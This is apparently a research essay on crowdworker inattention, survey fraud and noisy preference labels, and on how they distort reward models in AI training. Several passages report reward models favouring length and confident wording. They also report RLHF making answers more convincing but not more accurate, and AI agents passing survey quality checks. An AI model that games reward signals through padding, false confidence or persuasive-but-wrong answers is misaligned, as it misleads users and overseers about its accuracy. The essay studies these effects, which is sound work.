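The psychologist Jon Krosnick applied satisficing to surveys in 1991. A careful answer takes work, since people have to understand the question, search their memory, form a judgment and match it to one of the options. Someone who satisfices takes the first option that seems acceptable or, at the extreme, picks at random. In Krosnick's theory, people do this more when the task is hard, when they are less able and when they care less. A failed attention check could reflect weaker ability, which media habits might cause, or weaker motivation, which the job might cause.

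Kung and colleagues (2018) describe two common kinds of attention check. An instructed-response item appears among ordinary questions and specifies which answer to select. An instructional manipulation check hides the instruction in a longer text. Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009) introduced the second kind in *Instructional manipulation checks*. Their version looked like a question about which sports people play, but the text above it included an instruction to ignore the sports and click on the title.

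Of 213 participants at New York University, 46% failed the check, many by clicking on the sports. Those who failed also missed details in another question, which asked everyone how much they would pay for a soda on a hot beach. The soda came from either a fancy resort or a run-down grocery store, and the two versions of the question differed by only two or three words. Participants who passed the check offered $3.04 for the resort's soda and $2.05 for the store's, while those who failed showed no reliable difference. Similarly, a rater comparing AI answers can easily choose the wrong one after missing two or three words.

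In a second study, 50 of 144 people failed the reading check, and Oppenheimer and colleagues made them try again until they passed. Most needed only one more attempt. After passing, these people offered $3.23 for the resort's soda and $2.13 for the store's, much like everyone else. This suggests they had first failed from lack of effort rather than lost ability. The study took place nine years before TikTok's worldwide launch, so more than a third of a group of university participants could fail a reading check without the influence of short videos.

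However, passing attention checks was only a weak sign of careful answers elsewhere in a September 2018 survey of 1,440 MTurk workers. In *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020) used two instructed-response items and five less obvious tests, such as whether people's stated age matched their year of birth. Of those who passed both items, 13.6% failed at least one of the other tests, compared with 18.9% of those who failed one item.

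Workers also learn what checks look like. Kennedy and colleagues avoided the hidden-instruction format because people who take surveys regularly recognize it easily. In August 2018, the 700 American workers in *Upon Repeated Reflection* had completed a median of about 5,500 earlier tasks. Someone with that much practice may recognize a check immediately and skim the rest. Checks can also change the attention they are meant to measure. Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues, in *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects*, describe earlier findings that people pay more attention and reason more systematically after seeing one.

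### Failure rates since 2009

For years, MTurk workers had a good reputation. Kennedy and colleagues cite several comparisons, including one by Hauser and Schwarz, in which MTurk workers gave better data than students. Practice with attention checks may have contributed to the workers' better results.

Researchers began to report much worse data in the summer of 2018. Chmielewski and Kucker (2020) ran the same kind of study in four waves before, during and after that summer. More people failed the data-quality checks, a widely used personality test became less reliable, and well-established findings no longer appeared. Screening out bad responses reduced these problems.

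Later studies mostly compare platforms. *Data Quality of Platforms and Panels for Online Behavioral Research* (Peer, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) compared MTurk with Prolific, a platform built for research; CloudResearch, which vets MTurk workers; and panels from the survey companies Qualtrics and Dynata. Three of the researchers worked at Prolific, which gives the pass rates in its own *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* (2025) used three checks and included Pollfish, which recruits people through phone apps.

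| Study | Group | Measure | Failed |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Oppenheimer and colleagues (2009) | New York University participants | One check | 35–46% |
| Kennedy and colleagues (September 2018) | MTurk | At least one of two checks | 48% |
| Peer and colleagues (2021) | MTurk | At least one of two checks | 52% |
| | CloudResearch | | 49% |
| | Prolific | | 31% |
| | Qualtrics and Dynata | | 78% each |
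| *Evaluating mobile-based data collection* (2025) | MTurk | Average over three checks | 24% |
| | Qualtrics | | 21% |
| | Pollfish | | 16% |
| | Prolific | | 7% |

The last four figures overstate any improvement because they are averages per check, not the share of people who failed at least one. If a person has a 24% chance of failing each check and the failures are independent, the chance of failing at least one of two is 1 − 0.76², or 42%. It would be lower if the same people tended to fail both. By this estimate, MTurk workers failed about as often in the 2025 study as in 2018. But the checks were different, and a difference in difficulty could hide a decline in attention or create the appearance of one.

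The record therefore shows a sudden fall on one platform in 2018 and no clear trend since. If feeds and videos were steadily eroding attention, the decline should have appeared gradually and on every platform, because workers on Prolific are exposed to the same media. These studies can't rule out a slow underlying decline, since none of them gave the same checks to similar workers from 2009 onward. *Data Quality of Online and Laboratory Participant Pools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has started to compare the same pools in repeated waves, but its figures are still provisional.

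MTurk data may still be worse than the platform's results on attention checks suggest. Kay (2025) gave people 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". On Prolific and on Connect, CloudResearch's own platform, people who agreed with one statement tended to disagree with its opposite for most pairs. On MTurk, over 96% of the pairs were positively correlated, meaning that people who agreed more with one statement also tended to agree more with its opposite. Neither common attention checks nor recruiting only workers with high reputations solved the problem.

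People who click at random would produce correlations near zero. A positive correlation requires a pattern, such as some people clicking near the top of every scale and others near the middle. The bad answers in Kay's samples were therefore partly systematic errors. A rater who always chose the answer on the left would also make systematic errors.

Alarming figures about online survey data don't always reflect inattention. Webb and Tangney (2022) concluded that fewer than 3% of the responses to their MTurk survey came from humans, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Of their 529 respondents, 193 weren't eligible, 136 failed a quiz about the consent form and 60 didn't finish. Attention checks were counted only for the remaining 140, and 16 of them (11%) failed at least one. Someone who takes a survey they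 don't qualify for may be dishonest or desperate for work but still read carefully. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers*, argue that many causes of bad data lie in how researchers design studies and recruit people.

### Fraud, pay, practice and phones

Fraud is the best-supported cause of the 2018 decline. Kennedy and colleagues checked the internet addresses of 24,930 people in 38 surveys that were open only to Americans. By the summer and fall of 2018, about 20% of respondents were connecting from abroad or through a rented server that hid their location. The figure had already been above 15% in one month of 2015. In another company's test, about half of the respondents who hid their location called an eggplant a "brinjal", the usual word in Indian English.

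In an August 2018 survey, 2.8% of respondents with ordinary American IP addresses failed one of the less obvious tests, compared with 23.9% of those who hid their location and 32.0% of those who openly connected from abroad. Some people in the last two groups may have been trying hard in a second language. They spent much longer than Americans on questions about American politics, probably because they were looking up the answers.

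Fraud explains much less of the ordinary inattention. In the September survey, 48% of all respondents failed at least one of the two attention checks, as did 41% of those with ordinary American addresses. Many honest workers weren't reading closely either, and it's unknown whether they read more closely five years earlier.

Working conditions are a natural explanation for that remaining inattention, as Santy and colleagues argue, but there is little evidence on pay. Oppenheimer and colleagues found no difference in failures between paid participants and those who took part for course credit. Supervision mattered more. Among students with no particular interest in psychology, 28.7% failed without supervision and 14.0% failed with it. The supervised group had only 57 people, but halving the failure rate without changing anyone's media habits suggests that the setting matters a lot.

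MTurk workers also have many complaints. Fowler, Jiao and Pitts (2022), in *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers*, analyzed almost 1,400 of their written comments. Such comments can show that workers find the work frustrating, but not how much their frustration worsens their work. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* is a registered plan for an experiment with about 4,000 people that would vary base pay and measure how often workers use AI, which would give better evidence about one common shortcut.

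Long experience could make workers faster and more careless even as they get better at passing checks. In *Master Turkers*, Trenge and Griffith found that workers with MTurk's "Master" status gave less reliable answers on two established questionnaires than workers without it. High approval ratings don't guarantee careful work either. As *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* (2026) explains, academic researchers are usually expected to pay everyone who finishes a study, so a careless worker can keep a high rating. De Langis and colleagues studied raters with approval ratings of at least 95%, but those ratings are weaker evidence of careful reading than they sound.

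A workforce can also become less attentive on average without any individual worker doing so, because new people join. Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022) cite Arechar and Rand's finding that many new workers joined MTurk in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Samples became less attentive but also more diverse and more like the American population. A company looking only at its failure rate on attention checks might have concluded that individual workers were becoming less attentive.

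There is less evidence about phones and multitasking. In the 2025 comparison, people on Pollfish, who answer on their phones, failed fewer checks than those on MTurk or Qualtrics but more than those on Prolific. Answering on a phone evidently doesn't guarantee bad work, though the platforms also differ in whom they recruit and how. The comparison doesn't show whether years of phone use weaken attention.

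*Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* comes closer to that question because it gave workers both attention checks and a questionnaire about their involvement with their phones. The researchers were studying data quality, so they asked the phone questions twice in different words to see whether people answered consistently. People who click carelessly also report their phone use carelessly, so comparing questionnaire scores with failed checks could easily mislead. Phone logs would avoid this problem.

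### Workers who ask a chatbot

With chatbots, a worker can submit work that looks careful without reading much. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) asked 161 Prolific workers to summarize scientific abstracts. They trained a program to distinguish summaries written before chatbots were widely available from ones written by ChatGPT and GPT-4, and estimated that about a third of the workers had used a language model. Records of pasting, which the program didn't use, supported this estimate. The program classified 55% of the summaries as AI-written when the worker had pasted in text, and 9% when they hadn't.

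In a second experiment with 720 workers, the researchers tried to prevent AI use. Asking workers directly not to use AI and showing the abstract as an image reduced estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. A vaguer request to use their own words had little effect. Images are probably a weaker obstacle now that ordinary chatbots can read them. Asking workers whether they used AI doesn't work well either. Of 31 workers identified by strict criteria for AI use, such as finishing impossibly fast, only 11 admitted it.

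*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had seen signs of AI use in their data. The true figure could be higher, because AI text is hard to recognize, or lower, because researchers who had seen AI use were more likely to respond. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

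A worker who uses a chatbot may still be attentive, reading an abstract closely and then asking the chatbot to polish the summary. In Veselovsky and colleagues' study, AI-written summaries kept more of the essential keywords than human ones (40% compared with 31%), but were more alike. For a company that just wants a good summary, the AI-written ones might be an improvement.

Chatbot use is a bigger problem for preference comparisons, where a developer is paying for a person's own judgment. If a rater pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its verdict, the developer pays a human's price for an AI's opinion and records it as human feedback. Requiring written reasons, as HelpSteer3-Preference does, may catch lazy raters, but it also gives them a writing task they can hand to a chatbot. The figures above come from writing tasks, and raters may be less tempted to use AI when choosing between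 two answers, which takes only a click, though Veselovsky and colleagues expect workers to use it for multiple-choice tasks too.

Workers' use of AI also makes the newer attention checks harder to interpret. If more workers use a chatbot to read the instructions, failure rates will fall even if the workers themselves are reading less.

### Surveys with nobody answering

An AI agent can also take a whole survey on its own. In a 2025 study in PNAS, the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that such agents could pass the standard quality checks. A 2026 review, *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, says they now pass nearly all conventional checks and concludes that careful, coherent answers are no longer reliable evidence of good data.

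The fact that an agent can do this doesn't mean many people are using one. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and used an automated test to find agents. It flagged 11% to 16% of responses on MTurk but no more than 1% on any other platform. Most of the flagged responses looked like the work of older scripts that click through a form. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the researchers also ran three chatbots on the survey, which did better than humans on nearly all measures, while the flagged responses did much worse.

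Differences between people were several times as important. Platforms that recruit their own participants had better data than those that resell other companies' panels. So over the same period, some groups answered carefully and others didn't, even though all had access to the same apps.

Prolific, which recruits participants directly, paid for the study, developed the test and employs the study's lead author. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the test. In a trial, the test correctly identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. The AI surveys came from only five systems, though, and a fraudster might use a different one.

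*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) reports much higher numbers. Failure rates on its AI-detection tests ranged from 6% to 41% across seven platforms, compared with 2.4% for people tested in person. The two studies used different tests, and people who rush through a survey at home might fail such tests more often than people in a laboratory. Rushing could explain a 6% failure rate, but 41% would be hard to explain without a lot of automation or very careless participants. Developers who buy feedback from an open marketplace should probably take both automation and carelessness seriously.

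### How large the missing link could be

None of these crowdworker studies compares people's media habits with the accuracy of their AI ratings, but a rough calculation gives an idea of how strong a connection to expect. Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.4 between engagement with short videos and attention. Suppose that attention correlates at 0.2 with labeling accuracy. That figure is plausible. In the two surveys by Kennedy and colleagues, the different signs of careless answering correlated with one another at only 0.32 and 0.16 on average.

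If videos are related to accuracy only through attention, and the relationships are roughly linear, the two correlations multiply:

−0.4 × 0.2 = −0.08

With a correlation this weak, about 52.5% of people who watch more than average would have below-average accuracy, compared with 50% if viewing and accuracy were unrelated. If raters are right 75% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points, a rater whose viewing is one standard deviation above average would be right about 74.4% of the time. If viewing time is what matters, the implied correlation is only −0.04, because Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of just −0.20 between viewing time and cognition.

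The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that viewing is linked to accuracy only through attention. Without it, correlations of −0.4 and 0.2 are mathematically compatible with almost any correlation between viewing and accuracy, from −0.98 to 0.82. Heavy viewers might sleep less, for example, or prefer short, lively answers even when they read everything, and either could make the link stronger. They might also use chatbots more, which could raise their measured accuracy. The calculation also assumes that videos cause poor attention, but some or all of the −0.4 correlation may exist because poor attention leads people to watch more videos.

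A correlation of −0.08 would be very hard to detect in the studies done so far. Ghafouri and colleagues tested 97 social media users, and a study of that size can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.28 or stronger.

### A study that could measure it

To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.08, researchers would need about 1,200 raters, even with a perfect measure of each person's accuracy. Forty comparisons per person, about an hour's work, would give only a rough measure. If accuracy varies as in the example above, that imprecision would weaken the observed correlation to about −0.06, and the study would need roughly 2,100 raters. Paying them $12 an hour would cost about $25,000.

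Every comparison would need a known better answer, so the researchers could take two good answers and add an error to one of them, near the beginning in some pairs and near the end in others. If heavy viewers missed mainly the late errors, that would suggest they stop reading sooner. The raters would also take a test of sustained attention, so that the study could measure the assumed 0.2 directly. Viewing time would come from phone logs, with the raters' consent, and the researchers would record age, education, sleep and signs of chatbot use.

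This would show whether heavy viewers are worse raters but not whether the videos made them worse. To test that, the researchers could block feeds and short-video apps on the phones of a randomly chosen half of the raters for two weeks. Castelo and colleagues blocked all mobile internet instead. Both groups would rate 40 comparisons before the two weeks and another 40 after. With about 1,050 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect a difference in accuracy of about 1.2 percentage points.

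The researchers could also randomly assign some raters to be paid by the hour and others per comparison. If hourly pay raised accuracy by five points and blocking the apps raised it by less than one, a developer would know to spend money on hourly pay first.

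## What careless labels do to a trained model

When raters choose without reading, the effect on a model depends on how they choose. Guessing adds random error, while a habit such as picking the longer answer adds systematic error.

### Guessing and picking the longer answer

Suppose raters compare a short answer with a long one, and exactly one is correct. Careful raters make 60% of the choices and pick the correct answer 70% of the time, whether it is short or long. The other 40% of choices come from people who haven't read either answer. If these people choose at random, the correct answer wins 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62% of the time. If they pick the longer answer 90% of the time, a short correct answer wins only 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10% = 46% of the time, while a long correct answer wins 78%.

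The Bradley-Terry formula turns these percentages into scores:

| Who chooses | Short correct answer wins | Long correct answer wins | Score for being correct | Score for being longer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Careful raters only | 70% | 70% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 40% flip a coin | 62% | 62% | 0.49 | 0 |
| 40% mostly pick the longer answer | 46% | 78% | 0.55 | 0.71 |

If careless raters choose at random, the reward model still ranks the correct answer first, but by a smaller margin. If they favor longer answers instead, the reward model gives more weight to length than to correctness, so it ranks a long wrong answer above a short correct one. Reinforcement learning would then push the language model toward longer answers, which are usually easier to produce than correct ones.

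Collecting more labels can correct for random ratings, but not for a shared preference for longer answers. A majority of 15 careful raters picks the correct answer about 95% of the time. If 40% of ratings are random, it takes about 45 raters to do as well. If raters instead lean toward longer answers, a majority of 1,000 raters rejects the short correct answer about 99% of the time.

A developer could easily mistake one problem for the other. If the longer answer is correct in half of the pairs, the correct answer wins 62% of the time overall in both cases. The developer can see the difference only by looking separately at pairs where the longer answer is worse. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test set of roughly this kind, made from Arena votes. In each pair, one answer is at least 30% longer and has at least as much formatting, but the voter preferred the other.

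If careless raters pick the longer answer 90% of the time, the order reverses once more than a third of choices are careless. If they pick it only 60% of the time, two thirds of choices would have to be careless. Researchers don't seem to have measured how often real careless raters pick the longer answer, and 90% may be far too high.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that averaging doesn't remove a persistent shift in the same direction across raters, even if each rater works independently. Shared conditions, such as a stressful assignment, can also correlate raters' errors, which reduces the number of independent opinions. By a standard formula, 100 raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to only about nine independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and they have no measurements of raters' states.

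### Random flips

To study random error, researchers usually take an existing set of comparisons and swap the winner and loser in some of them at random. The share of labels swapped is only half the share of careless choices it represents, because an annotator who chooses at random is still right half the time. Swapping 30% of the labels therefore corresponds to annotators making 60% of their choices without reading anything.

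Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models from four language models on four public datasets. They conclude that performance is unaffected until 30–40% of labels are wrong, which slightly overstates how well the models held up. With 30% of labels swapped, 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 90% of their best accuracy, but one kept only 79%. A reward model that started at 70% accuracy and kept 79% of that would fall to about 55%, losing most of its advantage over guessing, which gives 50%.

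*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses random labels to represent fatigue and inattention. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, accuracy was 84% with clean labels, 80% with a quarter of the labels random and 76% with half of them random. The losses varied by type of comparison. With three quarters of the labels random, the reward model still got 87% of ordinary chat comparisons right, but only 55% of a set chosen to be tricky. Random error may therefore do the most harm on hard comparisons, where developers especially need good judgment.

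*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) measured how wrong labels affect the performance of trained language models. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising that share by 10 percentage points lowered performance by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model when 45% of labels were wrong, and made it worse only when the labels were completely random.

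Extra data seems to help with this kind of error. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), about a third of 300,000 labels were wrong, yet performance followed the same mathematical trend as with clean labels, with a slightly looser fit. The researchers suspect that the trend takes more comparisons to emerge when labels are noisy.

Wu, whose swap experiment tested whether raters recognize their own choices, also trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons. Wu measured the reward signal, which is the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. Swapping 16% of the labels halved this signal in a model with 86 million parameters, and swapping 33% halved it in a model with 2 billion. Accuracy fell only slightly, by 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with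 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

Wu and Shen and colleagues mostly found the same thing. If raters prefer an answer 95% of the time, the Bradley-Terry gap between its score and the other answer's is about 2.9. If 16% of their labels are swapped, the answer wins only 80% of the time and the gap falls to 1.4. A well-functioning reward model should therefore score clear pairs about half as far apart, because the labels are less reliable. Its accuracy can stay nearly the same, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher.

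Both teams also found that reward models became less confident rather than confidently wrong. In Wu's experiment, the share of predictions that were both confident and correct fell from 39% to almost zero as the labels became completely random, but confident mistakes did not become more common. One of Shen and colleagues' reward models even became better calibrated, meaning its confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

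A smaller signal doesn't necessarily make the final model worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that multiplying every score by the same number has the same effect as changing the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If random error only shrank every score by the same factor, a developer could compensate by loosening the penalty.

The scores in Wu's experiment shrank, and some also changed order. With 30% of labels swapped, the reward model ordered 20% of test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels. Accuracy fell by much less because some of these differences corrected wrong predictions. Two models trained separately on clean labels would probably also order some pairs differently, so the swapped labels may not account for the whole 20%.

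Wu also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the chosen answers with the clean reward model. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the chosen answers improved on a random pick, and with half the labels swapped they were no better. The corrupted models' own scores still rose as the number of answers increased, so a developer who watched only those scores would overestimate the improvement.

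The halving points are hard to apply elsewhere because the original labels already contained many errors. Wu infers that 10–15% were wrong from the 63% agreement between HH-RLHF's creators and their raters. The calculation used for PreferRead's raters would instead put HH-RLHF's error rate at about 25%. The smaller model would then have lost half its signal when about a third of its labels were wrong in total.

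Wu's most worrying result is that the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped, even though Wu chose the swaps without regard to length. When the labels were pure noise, the rank correlation between score and length was 0.39.

One possible reason is that a reward model can learn "longer is better" from a weak signal, but needs many consistent labels to learn what makes an explanation accurate. If so, training can turn some random error into systematic error, and averaging protects less than it seems to. However, the finding comes from two small reward models and a single dataset. Wu notes that companies' reward models typically have 7 to 70 billion parameters or more, and the larger model in the experiment tolerated twice as many swaps as the smaller one.

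Wu then swapped particular labels instead of random ones. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the clearest winners left it largely intact. People also make most of their mistakes on close pairs, but Wu's result applies more to consistent errors than to careless guessing, because a rater who guesses gets half of the close pairs right and Wu mislabeled all of them. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the errors also fell mainly on close pairs, but the labels still favored the better answer more often than not, and the trend remained.

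Random votes do more damage when the models being ranked are nearly equal. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) estimates that if 10% of Arena votes came from people who didn't care, two of the three models it examined could move by five places. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of votes can change the top of a ranking. These results concern leaderboards, but a reward model that learns from thousands of varied pairs is less fragile.

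### When attention varies between comparisons

Xing describes a case in which raters have no systematic bias and the majority is right about every pair, but a Bradley-Terry model learns the wrong order. Of three answers, A is the best, B is second and C is the worst. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. This could happen if C contains an error that is obvious next to B but hard to see next to A, perhaps because A is organized differently.

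Score gaps in a Bradley-Terry model add up. The gap is 0.4 between A and B and 2.0 between B and C, so it should be 2.4 between A and C, and raters should prefer A to C about 92% of the time. They do so only 60% of the time, and no three scores can fit all these choices. The best fit gives C a score of 0, A a score of 0.98 and B a score of 1.11. B scores highest because raters noticed an error in C when they compared it with B but missed it when they compared it with A. More labels for the same pairs would only make this wrong order more certain.

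Even when low attention doesn't change the order of the answers, it increases the number of labels needed to find out which one is better. In Xing's model, halving the attention that a comparison gets roughly quadruples that number.

Xing calls the contradictions "cycles" because the gaps from A to B, B to C and back to A don't sum to zero. In the example, A beats both B and C, so a cycle doesn't have to look like rock-paper-scissors. A consistent preference for a familiar format or a certain length may produce no cycles, because a single score can represent it perfectly. A developer who searches the data for contradictions could therefore find minor problems and miss a strong preference for long answers.

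Xing looked for cycles in 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that Arena visitors can pick either answer, call a tie or reject both. Xing left out ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and then pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes, leaving 15,001 votes on 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in the results took the form of cycles, which no single score per model can reproduce. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average, and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

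The cycles are probably real, but they are small. After allowing for chance, Xing estimates that using one score per model loses 0.0013 bits of information per vote, out of a possible one bit for a choice between two answers. When ties count as half a win for each side, the result weakens enough that chance could plausibly explain it.

Xing says the cycles are consistent with limited attention but don't prove it. Careful voters with different tastes can also produce them. If a third of voters rank three models A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Different prompts can have the same effect if one model is better at code and another at poetry.

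The estimated excess was largest for coding prompts, which Xing considers the hardest to judge. But the evidence for coding prompts alone is weak, and there was no excess for mathematics, even though checking a mathematical answer also takes close attention.

Records of how people choose, such as response times, could help distinguish pairs that are nearly equal from pairs whose differences don't show in the choices. Xing reanalyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. How much closer one bar was could barely be inferred from their choices, but it did affect their response times, which averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

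The same people were more likely to choose a bar they had looked at for longer. An extra second of looking was associated with about the same change in their choices as a one-step improvement in the bar's angle. As with the recordings of raters' reading, it's unclear whether the looking caused the preference or followed from it. Judging bars is much simpler than judging text, so the time raters spend looking at text may be harder to interpret.

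### Length, lists and confidence

By 2024, researchers had found that reward models often favor long answers regardless of quality. They have since found many similar biases. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) tests whether reward models prefer extra paragraphs, bold type and exclamation marks, among other things.

These biases could come from hurried raters, who can see an answer's length and layout without reading it, or from the training process. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared people's choices with those of models. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. One rewrite turned a plain remark about exercise and blood pressure into a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, three people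 judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and reward models and AI judges compared the same kinds of pairs.

The models disagreed with the majority of people 39% of the time. People were slightly less likely to choose answers with more of these features (average correlation −0.12), while a reward model was more likely to choose them (0.36). People and reward models agreed most about lists, which both tended to favor.

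Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, the one with jargon won 54% of the time. That preference is slight, yet the trained reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs. Answers with lists won 65.5% of the time against answers without them.

These figures suggest that a reward model can exaggerate a slight preference in its training data. They don't show that the original raters were careless, since answers with lists or technical terms may also have been better in other ways. But if careless raters favor such features, a small number of them may be enough to affect the model.

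Rewarding confident language is more dangerous, because a hurried reader may have nothing else to go on. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models by adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to some answers. Adding such a phrase to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models scored the blunt one higher than the hedged one, although the hedged one would do less harm.

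Training can then make answers more convincing without making them more accurate. Wu cites Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that people judging under a time limit approved more of a model's answers after RLHF, even though the answers were no more correct.

Trying to remove a reward model's bias toward long answers can create a bias against them. Fein and colleagues gave reward models a wrong answer to a math problem and a correct one that was either about 170 words long or padded to about 480. An older reward model strongly favored the padded version. Several newer models, trained on data selected to remove that preference, were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded.

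Lamparth and colleagues found that correcting for length can make other biases worse. They trained a small language model with a penalty on long answers. At the highest penalty they tried, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedges because they add words, and that reward models already score confident answers higher.

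They also reviewed 30 published studies of methods for correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that its method removed a bias without creating or worsening another. To check this, a developer has to use the corrected reward model to train a model or select answers, then measure whether the resulting answers are more accurate and whether they have become more confident or flattering.

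AI judges can have a stronger length bias than people do. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), the older model GPT-4o-mini favored longer answers by 11 percentage points more than people did, and the average gap across all judges was about 5 points. Two small models favored length slightly less than people did. Replacing careless raters with an AI judge could therefore reduce or increase the bias, depending on the judge.

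### Training methods that allow for bad labels

Some training methods try to correct for bad labels mathematically. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO adjusts the model to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it fits the labels. The corrected version is

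corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the label as given − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

where ε is the share of labels that are wrong. The formula subtracts the expected effect of the wrong labels. In the example with 40% coin flips, ε is 0.2 and the correct answer wins 62% of the time. The correction turns this into (62 − 20) / 0.6 = 70%, exactly the careful raters' preference. At ε = 0.5 the formula divides by zero, because labels that are pure noise contain nothing to recover.

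When careless raters favor length, the same correction strengthens the wrong preference. With ε still at 0.2, it lowers the short correct answer's 46% to (46 − 20) / 0.6 = 43%.

A more flexible method lets the chance of a wrong label vary from pair to pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) trains a separate network to estimate that chance from the prompt and the two answers. In principle, such a network could learn that people often miss errors in long answers. But *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that methods that estimate the pattern of labeling errors can be brittle in reward modeling, because the pattern is hard to identify accurately.

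In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) tested training methods on both kinds of error. In one set of experiments they flipped labels at random, and in another they flipped labels based on answer length, so that the data favored shorter answers. Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO when at least 20% of labels were flipped by length.

Their own method, GAPO, held up better, though they ran the comparison themselves. It makes a small change to the model that weakens its preferences, then gives less weight to pairs whose preference collapses. GAPO cannot determine which answer is correct. If most of the labels shared the same bias, the biased preference could look stable, and GAPO would probably perform poorly.

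Developers can also look for suspicious labels and reverse them. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reported that this improved a reward model. In *RLTHF* (2025), researchers reversed every label that a trained model disagreed with, which made up 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in a dataset of summaries. Language models trained on the revised labels improved more than those trained on the originals, which suggests that many of the reversed labels had been wrong.

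But a reward model that has learned to favor length will flag correct labels as errors. In the invented example, it scores the long wrong answer higher, so it would flag the 46% of choices that went to the short correct one. Most of those choices came from careful raters, and reversing them would remove the evidence that the reward model was wrong.

A small set of reliable labels can prevent this. *CleanRM* (2026) notes that a developer generally can't work out error rates from the noisy labels alone, and uses a few clean ones to estimate them. In the example, 100 judgments by careful raters would reveal a serious problem, because about 70 would favor the short correct answer, whereas the full dataset predicts 46. The developer would still have to find people who read closely, which would be harder if the decline McNeill describes affected everyone.

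## Ratings from ordinary users and the pull of engagement

A rater can read two answers carefully and still pick the worse one because it is more flattering. If years of liking and swiping have made people more willing to reward whatever pleases them immediately, media habits could affect human feedback even without weakening attention. Lerman warns against treating what people do, what they prefer and what they value as the same thing, since clicks and views show only what people do. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer is a similar signal, because users have no particular reason to think carefully before giving one.

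### The GPT-4o update

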